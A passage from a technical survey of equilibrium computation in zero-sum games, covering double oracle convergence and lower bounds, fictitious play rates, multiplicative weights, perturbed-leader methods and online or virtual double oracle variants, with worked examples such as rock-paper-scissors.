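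Thus, in every round with a positive gap, at least one oracle returns an unlisted action. The players have 2N actions between them and start with two on the lists, so this can happen at most 2N − 2 times. Double oracle therefore solves at most 2N − 1 restricted games, and the last one yields an equilibrium. The two-road game, with N = 2, reached this maximum of three. For any starting lists, *CAP-DO* (2026) bounds the number of expansions by the total number of actions initially missing from the two lists.

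The argument assumes exact oracles and exact solutions of the restricted games. If a learned oracle misses the best action, the lists can stop growing while a player still has a profitable deviation, and the computed bracket may not contain v.

### Rock, paper, scissors and N − 3 useless actions

An example is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, where each player also has N − 3 useless actions that lose to rock, paper and scissors and tie with each other. Both lists start with the same useless action, and both oracles break ties in favor of rock.

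| Restricted game | Actions on each list | Its equilibrium | L | U | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one useless action | the useless action | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | the same, rock | rock | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | the same, rock, paper | paper | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | the same, rock, paper, scissors | rock, paper and scissors, 1/3 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, rock, paper and scissors each beat the useless action, and the oracles return rock. Both players therefore choose rock in the second game, and the best response is paper. Paper beats both rock and the useless action, so both players choose paper in the third game, and the best response is scissors. In the only equilibrium of the fourth game, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No action in the full game earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the algorithm stops.

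The run is the same for N = 10 and N = 2¹⁰⁰, and takes four small linear programs and eight oracle calls. By contrast, a million uniform draws from 2¹⁰⁰ actions would almost certainly include no useful ones. Exploitability stays at its maximum of 2 for three rounds and falls to 0 in the fourth and last, so someone tracking only exploitability would see no progress until the end.

The lists do improve during those rounds. With rock and paper available, a player could play rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. The best replies, paper and scissors, each earn only 1/3 against this mixture, so if both players used it, the exploitability would be 2/3. Double oracle does not find the mixture because scissors is not yet in the restricted game and nothing else beats paper.

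### When the gap grows

Exploitability can also rise from one round to the next. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) give an example with three actions in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. The second action beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. If both lists start with only the first action, each player could gain 1 by switching to the second, so the exploitability is 2. In the next round both players choose the second action, and each could gain 2 by switching to the third, so the exploitability is 4. The third restricted game is the full game, so the exploitability drops to 0.

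This matters if a run has to end early. McAleer and colleagues therefore propose *anytime double oracle*, which solves two half-restricted games in each round. In each game, one player is confined to the list and the opponent may use any action in the full game. The solution gives the confined player the least exploitable mixture on the list. The lists only grow, so the old mixture remains available and exploitability never rises. In the three-action example, it falls from 2 to 4/3, with probability 2/3 on the first action and 1/3 on the second. The method also ends at an exact equilibrium. Every round before the last adds an unlisted action for at least one player, so there are at most 2N − 1 rounds, as with ordinary double oracle. However, a half-restricted game still has N actions on one side, so solving it takes many further oracle calls.

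Another safeguard needs no extra oracle calls. A strategy's guarantee against the full game does not change when the lists grow, so a program can store the defender strategy with the highest L so far and the attacker strategy with the lowest U so far, and return those two when time runs out. Their exploitability is the stored U minus the stored L, and this difference cannot rise from one round to the next. In the three-action game it would stay at 2 in the second round.

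### What the termination proof leaves open

The proof shows that the algorithm terminates, but it gives only a weak limit on how long that takes. For the route game with k = 40, the limit of 2N − 1 is about 2.2 trillion restricted games. If the algorithm needed close to that many, the restricted game would grow as large as the full one, and solving the full game directly would have been faster. The limit depends only on the number of actions, so it is the same for easy and hard games with the same number of actions.

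*Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) points out that it is easy to build games in which the equilibrium plays every action, so double oracle has to list them all. The string-guessing game is one example, but Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle can reach an approximate equilibrium of this game much sooner. The hider adds a new string, the guesser adds the same string in the next round, and so on. Whenever both lists contain the same t strings, the exploitability is 1/t, so it reaches 0.1 in the 19th restricted game for any N above 10.

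That count depends on how the hider's oracle breaks ties. It holds if the oracle returns a listed string whenever one is among the best responses. If it instead returns a new string whenever it can, then from the second round on the hider's list has one string that the guesser's lacks. The hider plays that string, and the guesser could win every time by naming it, so the exploitability stays at 1 until the strings run out. Zhang and Sandholm also construct games with very small equilibria on which double oracle takes exponentially many rounds.

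A cleverer choice of the mixture to respond to does not remove the problem in general. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study rules that compute this mixture from the payoffs of the restricted game alone. For any such rule, starting action and N, they construct a symmetric game with N actions per player in which the process either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every action. So no such rule can have a general guarantee better than N − 1 rounds. In some of these games a single action is an equilibrium, and a different sequence of mixtures leads to it in three rounds, but choosing that sequence requires knowing the full payoff matrix.

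The unknown number of rounds also affects algorithms built on double oracle. *Online double oracle* replaces the linear program with a learning rule. Wang and colleagues report that its error after T learning rounds is of order √(k ln k / T), where k is the length of the longer list at the end of the run. Nobody knows k beforehand, and its only general upper bound is N.

### Infinitely many actions

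If an action is a vector of real numbers, such as a division of troops among battlefields, the number of actions N is infinite and the termination proof no longer applies. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence if the payoff changes continuously with both players' actions and each player's set of actions is compact, which for vectors of real numbers means that it is bounded and contains its boundary.

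With a tolerance ε > 0, double oracle then stops after finitely many rounds with an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes over a finite list of actions. With ε = 0, it may run forever, but some subsequence of its strategies still converges, and the limit of any convergent subsequence is an equilibrium. The full sequence may not converge. For example, if one player has two copies of every action, the oracle may alternate between the copies, so the strategies keep switching even as the payoffs converge.

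In some continuous games, every equilibrium spreads its probability over uncountably many actions. Even in these games, for any ε > 0, double oracle finds finite lists of actions that support an ε-Nash equilibrium. Adam and colleagues use this to prove that every continuous game has an ε-Nash equilibrium on finitely many actions.

They leave the speed of convergence as an open problem, but a packing argument gives a crude bound on the number of rounds. Choose a distance d such that moving an action by less than d changes its payoff by less than ε/2, whatever the opponent does. If both new best responses lie within d of listed actions, neither improves on the restricted value u by more than ε/2, so the gap is at most ε and the algorithm stops. Every other round adds at least one action that is d or more away from everything on its player's list, and a compact set can contain only finitely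 many actions spaced at least d apart.

Suppose each action is a number between 0 and 1, payoffs change by at most 1 per unit of movement, and ε = 0.1. Then d = 0.05, each player can have at most 21 actions that are at least d apart, and double oracle solves at most 41 restricted games. If each action is a list of ten such numbers, and the distance between two actions is the largest difference in any coordinate, the limit per player rises to 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion.

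The starting lists can greatly affect how fast the algorithm converges. Adam and colleagues tested a game in which two players each divide one unit of force among three battlefields, and a lead of c = 1/32 on a battlefield wins it outright. Runs that started from the three ways of sending everything to one battlefield converged much faster than runs from a random division. A best response in this game typically shifts force by multiples of c, so runs from the three extreme divisions only add actions on a grid with spacing 1/32, which has 561 points.

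*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the convergence result to games with several players and arbitrary continuous payoffs. Such games have no single value to bound from above and below, so they also need a different stopping test.

### Bounds that depend on the shape of the payoffs

Assos and colleagues prove a bound that depends on measures from learning theory instead of the number of actions. It applies to a variant of double oracle in which the players take turns.

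1. On the attacker's turn, the defender keeps to the list and the attacker may use any action. The algorithm computes an ε-Nash equilibrium of this half-restricted game and adds every attacker action in its support to the attacker's list.
2. On the defender's turn, the roles are reversed.
3. If either turn has changed the value of the restricted game by ε or less, the algorithm stops. It returns each player's strategy from the half-restricted game in which that player was confined to the list.

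The returned strategies form a 5ε-Nash equilibrium. To solve a half-restricted game, the player restricted to a list of n actions runs multiplicative weights, a learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well, while the oracle computes the opponent's best responses. The number of oracle calls is proportional to log n/ε².

The bound on the number of rounds uses two measures of complexity. Both are easiest to define when each row of the payoff matrix assigns a 0 or a 1 to every column.

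The *threshold dimension* is the length of the longest staircase in the matrix. A staircase of length m consists of m rows and m columns that can be ordered so that the entries are 1 on and above the diagonal and 0 below it.

The *Littlestone dimension* of a matrix is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner in a guessing game. The adversary picks a row and names columns one at a time. The learner, who knows the matrix but not the row, predicts the entry in each column and then hears the right answer. The adversary may change the row at any time, as long as the new row fits all the answers so far. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the dimension equals the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path of answers fits some row. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) gives the definition and the theorem. The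 Littlestone dimension of a game is the larger of the values for its rows and its columns.

Two games with eight actions per player show the difference.

- In the string-guessing game with three bits, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. No row contains two 1s, so the threshold dimension is 1. A learner who always predicts 0 makes at most one mistake, because the first 1 identifies the row. The Littlestone dimension is 1, and it stays 1 however long the strings are.
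- In the bigger-number game, both players name a number from 0 to 7, and the defender earns 1 if the defender's number is at least as large as the attacker's. The whole matrix is a staircase, so the threshold dimension is 8. The adversary can name 4, then 2 or 6, then an odd number, and call every prediction wrong. Three mistakes leave a single row, so the Littlestone dimension is 3.

With N numbers instead of eight, the bigger-number game has threshold dimension N and Littlestone dimension log₂ N, rounded down. No game with N actions per player has a larger Littlestone dimension.

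A long run of the alternating algorithm produces a long staircase of mixed strategies. In every round except the last, the attacker's turn lowers the restricted value by more than ε and the defender's turn then raises it by more than ε. The values all lie between 0 and 1, so in a run of T rounds, about εT/2 of the values reached after the attacker's turn fall within the same interval of width ε/2, whose upper end we call θ. For an attacker's list and a defender's list from these rounds, the restricted game has value at most θ if the defender's list is from an earlier round than the attacker's, and at least θ + ε/2 if it is from the same round or a later one. The optimal mixed strategies on these lists therefore form a staircase, so a game with no long staircases among its mixed strategies cannot have a long run.

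Mixed strategies can form much longer staircases than single actions, and this is where the bound becomes large. For payoffs of 0 and 1 and a Littlestone dimension of D, the number of rounds is at most

C^(D/ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a constant that does not depend on the game. A second bound can be smaller when D is much larger than the threshold dimension. It is a power of 1/ε whose exponent grows in proportion to the threshold dimension and to the square of the VC dimension, which is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every pattern of 0s and 1s. Similar bounds hold for payoffs between 0 and 1.

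The paper does not specify C, so suppose it is 2. A final error of 0.1 requires ε = 0.02. In the string-guessing game, where D = 1, the bound for a 0.1-Nash equilibrium is then 2²⁵⁰⁰ rounds. With 100-bit strings, that is far more than the number of actions, and ordinary double oracle needs 19 restricted games if ties are broken in favor of listed strings. In the bigger-number game with 2⁴⁰ numbers, D is 40 and the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, compared with about 2⁴¹ from simple counting. In a finite game, the theorem improves on counting only if D/ε² is small compared with log N.

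Its main contribution is to games with infinitely many actions, including games with discontinuous payoffs, which the theorem of Adam and colleagues does not cover. The string-guessing game with unlimited strings still has D = 1, so the algorithm stops. In the bigger-number game with all whole numbers, both dimensions are infinite and there is no equilibrium, because the opponent can beat any mixed strategy almost every time by naming a large enough number.

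Algorithms that rely on such oracles cannot avoid some exponential dependence on D. Hazan and Koren proved that no oracle algorithm can solve every finite game in a number of steps polynomial in log N, and since D is at most log₂ N, this rules out a bound polynomial in D. In the guessing game used to define D, a learner with unlimited computing power makes at most D mistakes. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* shows that if a learner can only request some row consistent with the answers so far, it can keep its mistakes to the order of 256ᴰ but cannot guarantee fewer than about 3ᴰ. According to *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025), even a randomised learner with a stronger oracle, which returns a row with the fewest errors on any set of examples, must make on the order of 2ᴰ mistakes in the worst case.

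## Averaging best responses: fictitious play and learning with small regret

Double oracle solves a new restricted game in every round, but another family of methods solves no games along the way. The two players play the full game many times, each following a simple rule based on the rounds so far, and their average play becomes the approximate equilibrium. A round can need as few as one best-response call per player, but the difficulty is that these methods may need many rounds.

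### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose the defender plays xₜ and the attacker plays yₜ in round t. A player's *regret* after T rounds is the amount by which the best single action, used in every round, would have beaten the player's own result against the same opponent play. For the defender, who receives the payments, and the attacker, who makes them, the regrets are

R(defender) = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ,

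R(attacker) = Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − minⱼ Σₜ (xₜᵀA)ⱼ.

Adding the two cancels the payments that the players actually made. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over the T rounds. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so Σₜ (Ayₜ)ᵢ equals T(Aȳ)ᵢ, and the same holds for the attacker. Dividing by T gives

(R(defender) + R(attacker))/T = maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ (x̄ᵀA)ⱼ = exploitability(x̄, ȳ).

If both average regrets are small, the average strategies therefore have small exploitability. The two players need not follow the same rule.

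The result applies only to the players' average strategies. In the one-bit string-guessing game, suppose the hider repeats 0, 1, 0, 1 and the guesser repeats 0, 0, 1, 1. Over each cycle of four rounds, the guesser wins half the time, neither player has any regret, and each player's average strategy is the equilibrium coin toss. But in any given round, each player uses one fixed string, which an opponent who knew it in advance could exploit.

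Only one player needs to learn. If the attacker sees the defender's mixed strategy xₜ before each round and best-responds to it, no fixed action can do better over the whole run, so the attacker's regret is at most zero. Assos and colleagues use this method to solve their half-restricted games.

### Fictitious play

The oldest of these methods is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950. In every round, each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play.

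In the additive route game, a player needs only one counter per road to record the opponent's past routes. Each round adds 1 to forty counters and repeats the sweep of 820 comparisons, so the work per round doesn't grow with the history. The oracle calls also give the exploitability of the current averages, as in double oracle.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they always choose the same action. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the sequence as one round of rock, three of paper, five of scissors, seven of rock, with each later run also two rounds longer than the one before. After nine rounds the counts are 1, 3 and 5. The best reply to that mixture earns 2/9, so the exploitability is 4/9. After t = 9q² rounds, for whole q, it is 4/(3√t), so reaching 0.01 takes about 18,000 rounds. Double oracle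 solved the same game exactly with four small linear programs. The N − 3 useless actions from the earlier example would not slow fictitious play either, because neither player returns to them after the first round.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach the set of equilibria in every finite zero-sum game, whatever the starting point and the tie-breaking, but they need not converge to a single equilibrium. Suppose the hider in the one-bit guessing game gets a third option, which loses 1/4 whatever the guesser names. The guesser is then in equilibrium when naming 0 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the guesser's average lies in that range, the hider takes the third option, which gives the guesser no reason to switch, so the guesser keeps naming the same string until the average leaves the range at the other end. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*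 (Moon, 2026) proves that in games of this kind no tie-breaking rule makes the guesser's average converge to a point. The average's exploitability still tends to zero, so a program should use exploitability to decide when to stop, rather than wait for the strategies to settle.

### Seventy-five years of rates

Robinson's argument bounds the error after t rounds by a quantity of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for an m × n payoff matrix. With ten actions per player, that is t^(−1/18), so cutting the error tenfold could take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

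Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). They show that in the string-guessing game with n strings, exploitability can fall as slowly as t^(−1/n) if an adversary breaks every tie. The proof builds the slow run for n strings from the slow run for n − 1. The guesser repeats one string while the hider raises the counts of the others to a common level, and both players then follow the slow run on those other strings. This requires the adversary to vary how it breaks ties. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. The conjecture therefore stayed open for games in which ties don't affect play.

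Wang settled that case in 2025 with a game of ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first move and the error falls only as t^(−1/3). In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that convergence can be even slower. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which exploitability is of order t^(−1/k) and no ties occur after a prescribed first move. The game with rate t^(−1/4) has 20 actions per player, and the one with rate t^(−1/6) has 44. So no bound of order t^(−c) with c > 0 holds for all games. The three developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

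The worst-case convergence rate of fictitious play for a given number of actions n is still unknown. The new games have exponents of about 1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows exponents of order 1/n.

### Why it slows down

When both players in a symmetric game always make the same choices, the exploitability is twice the *height* divided by the number of rounds. The height is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far.

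The rounds of rock-paper-scissors fall into phases, each with one run of rock, one of paper and one of scissors. Every phase adds 2 to the height and lasts 18 rounds longer than the one before. Convergence depends on this lengthening, because a longer phase spreads the same gain over more rounds. After t rounds, a phase lasts on the order of √t rounds, so the error is of order 1/√t. In a game where the phases stay short, fictitious play converges more slowly.

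The slow games do this by sending play back to earlier phases. In the construction of Abernethy and colleagues, stage q runs through the rock-paper-scissors phases q to 2q − 1. Play would then go on to phase 2q, but extra actions become best responses in turn, and their payoffs restore the score differences with which phase q + 1 begins, so stage q + 1 starts from there. A stage has q phases of length proportional to q, so it takes about q² rounds and adds about q to the height. After q stages, the number of rounds t is about q³ and the height is about q², so the height divided by t is about 1/q, or t^(−1/3). The resets also take about q² rounds each and hardly raise the height, so they affect only the constants.

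The payoffs are fixed before play begins, but they must trigger the resets at the right moment in every stage. The score of one extra action trails the leader's throughout a stage and overtakes it exactly when the last phase ends. Playing this action leads the player to the first reset action. Half of the reset actions lower the scores of all the older actions, and the other half raise them again to the required pattern. The enlarged game can then replace rock-paper-scissors, and each repetition of the construction adds 1 to k.

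Wang's earlier game reaches the same cubic rate with three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors that take turns, plus a tenth action that both players use only in the first round. By Wang's formulas, the exploitability after 38 million rounds is about 0.0011, roughly five times what it would be in plain rock-paper-scissors (about 0.0002).

The games with k ≥ 4 are far more extreme. For k = 4, the construction produces payoffs whose numerators have up to 320 digits, and the first stage alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues confirmed the predicted rate out to 6 × 10⁸⁸ rounds with an exact simulation that adds up long runs of identical choices in a single step. They do not claim that such large payoffs are necessary, and they give a seven-action game with rate t^(−1/3). These games rule out a general theorem, but they are little help in predicting ordinary runs, which are far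 shorter than 10⁶⁷ rounds.

For games with huge numbers of actions, a perhaps more worrying result is that fictitious play can run for exponentially many rounds before a player first uses an equilibrium action (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2010).

Changing the step size can speed up convergence. In round t + 1, fictitious play moves the average a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way to the new best response. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead pick the fraction that minimizes exploitability. If both players start at rock, the first step takes them 2/3 of the way to paper, the least exploitable mixture of rock and paper. Paper and scissors are both best responses to this mixture. If the tie is broken in favor of paper, the best step has length zero and the method is stuck, so they impose a small minimum step. They prove that the exploitability then falls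 in proportion to 1/T, which matches the rate of a continuous-time version of fictitious play. The constant depends on the payoff matrix, so the theorem does not give one guarantee for all games. With only oracles, each fraction the search tries also takes two more calls.

### Multiplicative weights

An opponent who doesn't follow fictitious play can also exploit a player who does. In the one-bit guessing game, suppose the guesser always names the string the hider has used most, and 0 in a tie. A hider who knows this can pick the other string every time. The guesser then never wins, though naming either string throughout would have won half the rounds.

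*Multiplicative weights* avoids this by playing a random mix of actions. For a defender with N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, every action starts with weight 1. In each round the defender plays each action with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies the weight of action i by e^(η(Ayₜ)ᵢ), where η > 0 is the *learning rate*. An action that has done well gains probability gradually, so no opponent can make the defender jump from one action to another.

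The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight W. If the defender's expected payoff in a round is p, Hoeffding's inequality shows that W grows in that round by a factor of at most e^(ηp + η²/8). It starts at N, and it ends at no less than the weight of the best single action, which is e^(ηG) if that action would have earned G in total. With P for the defender's own total, this gives

ηG ≤ ln N + ηP + η²T/8, and so G − P ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

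The learning rate η = √(8 ln N/T) keeps the regret to at most √(T ln N/2). If both players use the rule, their averages have exploitability at most √(2 ln N/T). This bound falls to 0.1 after 13,863 rounds when N = 2¹⁰⁰, which is also the number of draws in the earlier sampling proof.

Unlike the sampling proof, the rule doesn't need an equilibrium to sample from. But it changes the weight of every action in each round, and 2¹⁰⁰ updates are too many to compute. Hazan and Koren analyse a version that updates one randomly chosen weight per round, but it needs about N times as many rounds, so the total work is no smaller. A best-response oracle can find the action with the highest weight, since that action is the best response to the opponent's average play. It doesn't show how the rest of the weight is spread.

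### Adding noise before the oracle call

A player can keep its choice of action from changing abruptly, without storing any weights, by adding random noise to the past payoffs and taking the best action. James Hannan proposed this in 1957, and Kalai and Vempala developed it in 2005 as *follow the perturbed leader*. In the additive route game, the attacker draws one random number for each of the 1,640 roads, subtracts it from the road's total length so far, and calls the shortest-path routine. A small change in the totals then rarely changes the chosen route, and an opponent cannot predict the route exactly. Kalai and Vempala's method relies on payoffs that add up over a small number of components, such as roads.

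Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2019), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, remove that requirement. A player chooses a point w with d coordinates, and the loss may be any function that changes at a bounded rate as w moves. In each round the player draws d independent random numbers σ from an exponential distribution and plays the point that minimises

(total past loss at w) − σ·w.

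The regret has two sources. The noise moves the choice away from the best point, which adds regret of order 1/η if the noise has average size 1/η. The choice also moves whenever a new loss is added to the total, and each move adds more regret.

With one coordinate, the proof of the bound on these moves is short. Let G be the fastest rate at which any loss changes. Raising σ by 2G moves the minimiser at least as far right as both the old and the new minimiser were before. Since σ is exponential and therefore memoryless, a shift of 2G hardly changes its distribution when η is small, so the two minimisers are on average order η apart. The total regret is of order 1/η + ηT, or √T for the best η. With d coordinates, the regret bound is T^(2/3) times a polynomial in d.

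Finite games fit this setting. We can number the N actions in binary with d = ⌈log₂ N⌉ bits. Each point in the d-dimensional cube then represents a random action with independent bits, where each coordinate is the probability that the corresponding bit is 1. This lets Agarwal and colleagues find an approximate equilibrium using a number of oracle calls polynomial in log N and 1/ε.

This does not contradict Hazan and Koren's result ruling out such bounds, because the oracle here is stronger. It has to optimise the payoff plus an arbitrary bonus for each bit, and there may be no opponent strategy that produces those bonuses. Agarwal and colleagues consider the change moderate, since a linear term should not make a non-convex problem much harder. That is plausible for an integer-programming solver, which can include the bonuses in its objective, but a specialised routine, such as sorting boxes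 by probability over cost, cannot handle them. In the games behind Hazan and Koren's result, answering one perturbed query with ordinary oracle calls must take nearly √N steps, or the two results would conflict.

### Reaching equilibrium in about √N steps

Hazan and Koren's algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium with the ordinary oracles in time of order √N/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Multiplicative weights takes time of order N/ε², and no algorithm with the same oracles can improve on √N by more than logarithmic factors.

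Their method tracks the *leader*, the action that has done best against the opponent's play so far, using one oracle call per round. The best action in hindsight is the leader after the last round, so a learner whose total payoff stays close to the current leader's has small regret. Fictitious play chooses the current leader each round, and its regret can grow every time the leader changes, even if the lead only alternates between two actions.

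Hazan and Koren's *Leaders* algorithm runs many small multiplicative-weights learners side by side, and another learner chooses among these learners. Each small learner keeps only the most recent leaders. The learners differ in how many leaders they keep (2, 4, 8 and more) and in their learning rates. If only L different actions ever lead, the average regret after T rounds is of order √(L/T), and the work per round grows only with the logarithms of L and T.

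If there are many leaders, random sampling handles the early rounds. Suppose the actions are ranked by the last round in which each one leads. A random sample of about 2√N ln T actions contains one of the √N top-ranked actions with probability at least 1 − 1/√T. Let T₀ be the last round in which this action leads. A learner restricted to the sample can have small regret against this action through round T₀, when it is the best of all N actions. After round T₀, at most √N actions lead, and the Leaders algorithm can follow them. A final learner combines the two, so T₀ need not be known in advance.

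To solve a game, both players run this method against each other, or one runs it and the other uses fictitious play. The average regret is of order N^(1/4)/√T, much worse than that of multiplicative weights for the same number of rounds, but each round takes little computation.

The constants matter at practical sizes. For N = 2⁴⁰, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's explicit bound is about 9 × 10¹⁵ rounds. Multiplicative weights brings the exploitability to 0.1 in 5,545 rounds of 2⁴⁰ updates per player, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ updates per player in total. Hazan and Koren did not try to optimise the constants, but the proven advantage appears only in larger games, where √N is impractically large (about 10¹⁵ for N = 2¹⁰⁰).

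### Learning on a growing list

The remaining approach is to run multiplicative weights on a short list of actions, which the oracle extends as in double oracle. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of that name, in which each player does the following.

1. Start with one action on the list.
2. In each round, play the multiplicative-weights mixture over the list and observe the opponent's mixture.
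3. Call the oracle for the best response to the opponent's average play since the list last grew.
4. If the response is new, add it, reset all the weights to be equal, and start a new averaging window.

Within a window, the best listed action is as good as any action in the full game, because otherwise the oracle would have returned a new one and closed the window. The regret bound for multiplicative weights therefore applies to each window with the length of the list in place of N. Adding up the windows gives, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and final lists of k₁ and k₂ actions,

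exploitability ≤ √(k₁ ln k₁/(2T)) + √(k₂ ln k₂/(2T)).

If each final list has 100 actions, reaching an exploitability of 0.1 takes at most about 92,000 rounds, each with at most 200 weight updates, regardless of N.

A player can use the rule whatever the opponent does. Against someone who always plays rock, an equilibrium strategy breaks even, while a player using the rule learns to play paper. If the oracle's responses are only within ε of the best, the averages of two players using the rule still approach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

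The weak point is k, the length of the longer final list. Dinh and colleagues say it depends on the support of the equilibrium, and in their random matrices it levelled off as N grew, but they do not prove this. If k reaches N, the rate is worse than that of plain multiplicative weights.

Calling the oracle every round is also slow when one response takes hours. Dinh and colleagues propose adding an action only when it would reduce the regret within the window by more than a threshold. But checking the threshold requires the payoff of the best response, which only the oracle can supply, so the change slows the growth of the list without saving calls. Wang and colleagues instead check at intervals that grow with the logarithm of the list's length.

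### The weight a new action would have had

Resetting the weights discards everything the player has learned about the older actions. If a list grows one action at a time to 100, the resets contribute ln 2 + ln 3 + … + ln 100 ≈ 364 to the regret bound, compared with ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for a learner that has all 100 actions from the start.

*Virtual double oracle*, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps the old weights and gives each new action the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. This needs no replay of the past. Because payoffs are linear, an action's total payoff over τ rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy ȳ over those rounds. For defender action i, the reconstructed weight is

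w(i) = e^(ητ(Aȳ)ᵢ),

and the player only has to store the opponent's running average.

Suppose two listed actions have weights 2 and 1, and a new action is added with a reconstructed weight of 3. The player now plays the three actions with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the old actions keep their ratio of 2 to 1. Resetting the weights would instead give each action probability 1/3.

The regret proof for multiplicative weights carries over, except that the total weight now also jumps when an action joins the list. Each jump adds to the bound the logarithm of the factor by which the weight grows, which Wang and colleagues call the *insertion cost*. In the example, the weight jumps from 3 to 6, so the insertion cost is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If all 99 additions to a list of 100 had this insertion cost, the total would be about 69, compared with 364 for resets. The number of rounds the bound requires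 for a given accuracy is proportional to this total, so it would be about five times smaller.

In general, the rate improves from √(k ln k/T) to √(k/T) if, for each player, the total insertion cost plus the logarithm of the starting list's length is at most c·k for some constant c. This holds if no new action is given more than a fixed share of the play, such as 90%, when it is added.

Nothing in the algorithm guarantees this condition. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05, and after 10,000 rounds the oracle finds an action that would have earned 0.2 more per round than the best of up to 100 listed ones. The new action's weight is e¹⁰⁰ times the largest of theirs, so it takes practically all of the play, and this one insertion raises the log of the total weight by more than 95. Wang and colleagues support the condition with measurements but don't prove it. They also propose a discounted version,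 which divides the exponent of the reconstructed weights by a constant β. With β = 1 it uses the exact virtual weights, and as β grows it approaches the uniform reset. In their tests on small games, the best β varied from game to game. A further difficulty is that the learning rate that gives the √(k/T) bound depends on the final k, which isn't known in advance.

The √(k/T) rate also applies only to the actions the oracle has found by the end of the run. The exploitability in the full game is the exploitability over the two final lists plus whatever more the players could gain from actions outside them. In the third round of the rock-paper-scissors run, the exploitability over the lists was 0, and all the error came from the missing scissors. No theorem bounds how fast this extra term shrinks.

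## Proofs of what best-response oracles cannot do

For an arbitrary game, the fastest guarantee so far takes time of order √N, and the quicker methods depend on the length of their final action list, which nobody can bound in advance. Better analysis could not close the whole gap, because some games are slow for every algorithm that learns about them through best-response oracles. Other games are slow for double oracle, but a different method solves them quickly. In a further group, the algorithm may need few calls, but each call is an NP-hard problem. The proofs use different games and assumptions, so a slow run of double oracle does not show that the game is hard.

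### A peak hidden among 2ᵈ strings

Hazan and Koren consider algorithms that have a value oracle and an exact best-response oracle for each player. They prove that every such algorithm, randomised or not, needs time of order √N/(log N)³ on some N × N game with payoffs between 0 and 1 to find the value to within 1/4 with probability above 2/3. This accuracy is modest, since guessing 1/2 always gives an error of at most 1/2.

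The proof starts from a problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. Take all strings of d bits and call two strings neighbours if they differ in one bit. Each string has a whole-number height, which an algorithm can look up one string at a time. Every string except the highest has a higher neighbour. The task is to find out whether the greatest height is even or odd.

Climbing from neighbour to neighbour always reaches the peak, but the climb can be extremely long. In 2006, Scott Aaronson sharpened Aldous's result by showing that for some heights any algorithm needs on the order of 2^(d/2)/d² look-ups to find the peak with probability above 2/3. Looking up 2^(d/2) random strings and climbing from the highest comes close to this bound. The best of √N random draws from the N = 2^d strings usually ranks near the top √N, and each step of the climb gains at least one rank, so about √N steps are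 enough. Hazan and Koren's own √N algorithm follows the same plan, with past leaders in place of strings.

They turn the puzzle into a game in which each player picks one of the N = 2ᵈ strings. The attacker pays the defender 1 if the defender's string is higher than the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. But if both pick the peak, the payment is 1/4 when the peak's height is even and 3/4 when it is odd. Both players picking the peak is an equilibrium, because a defender who switches earns 0 and an attacker who switches pays 1. So the value of the game is 1/4 or 3/4, and an algorithm that can tell these apart has solved the puzzle.

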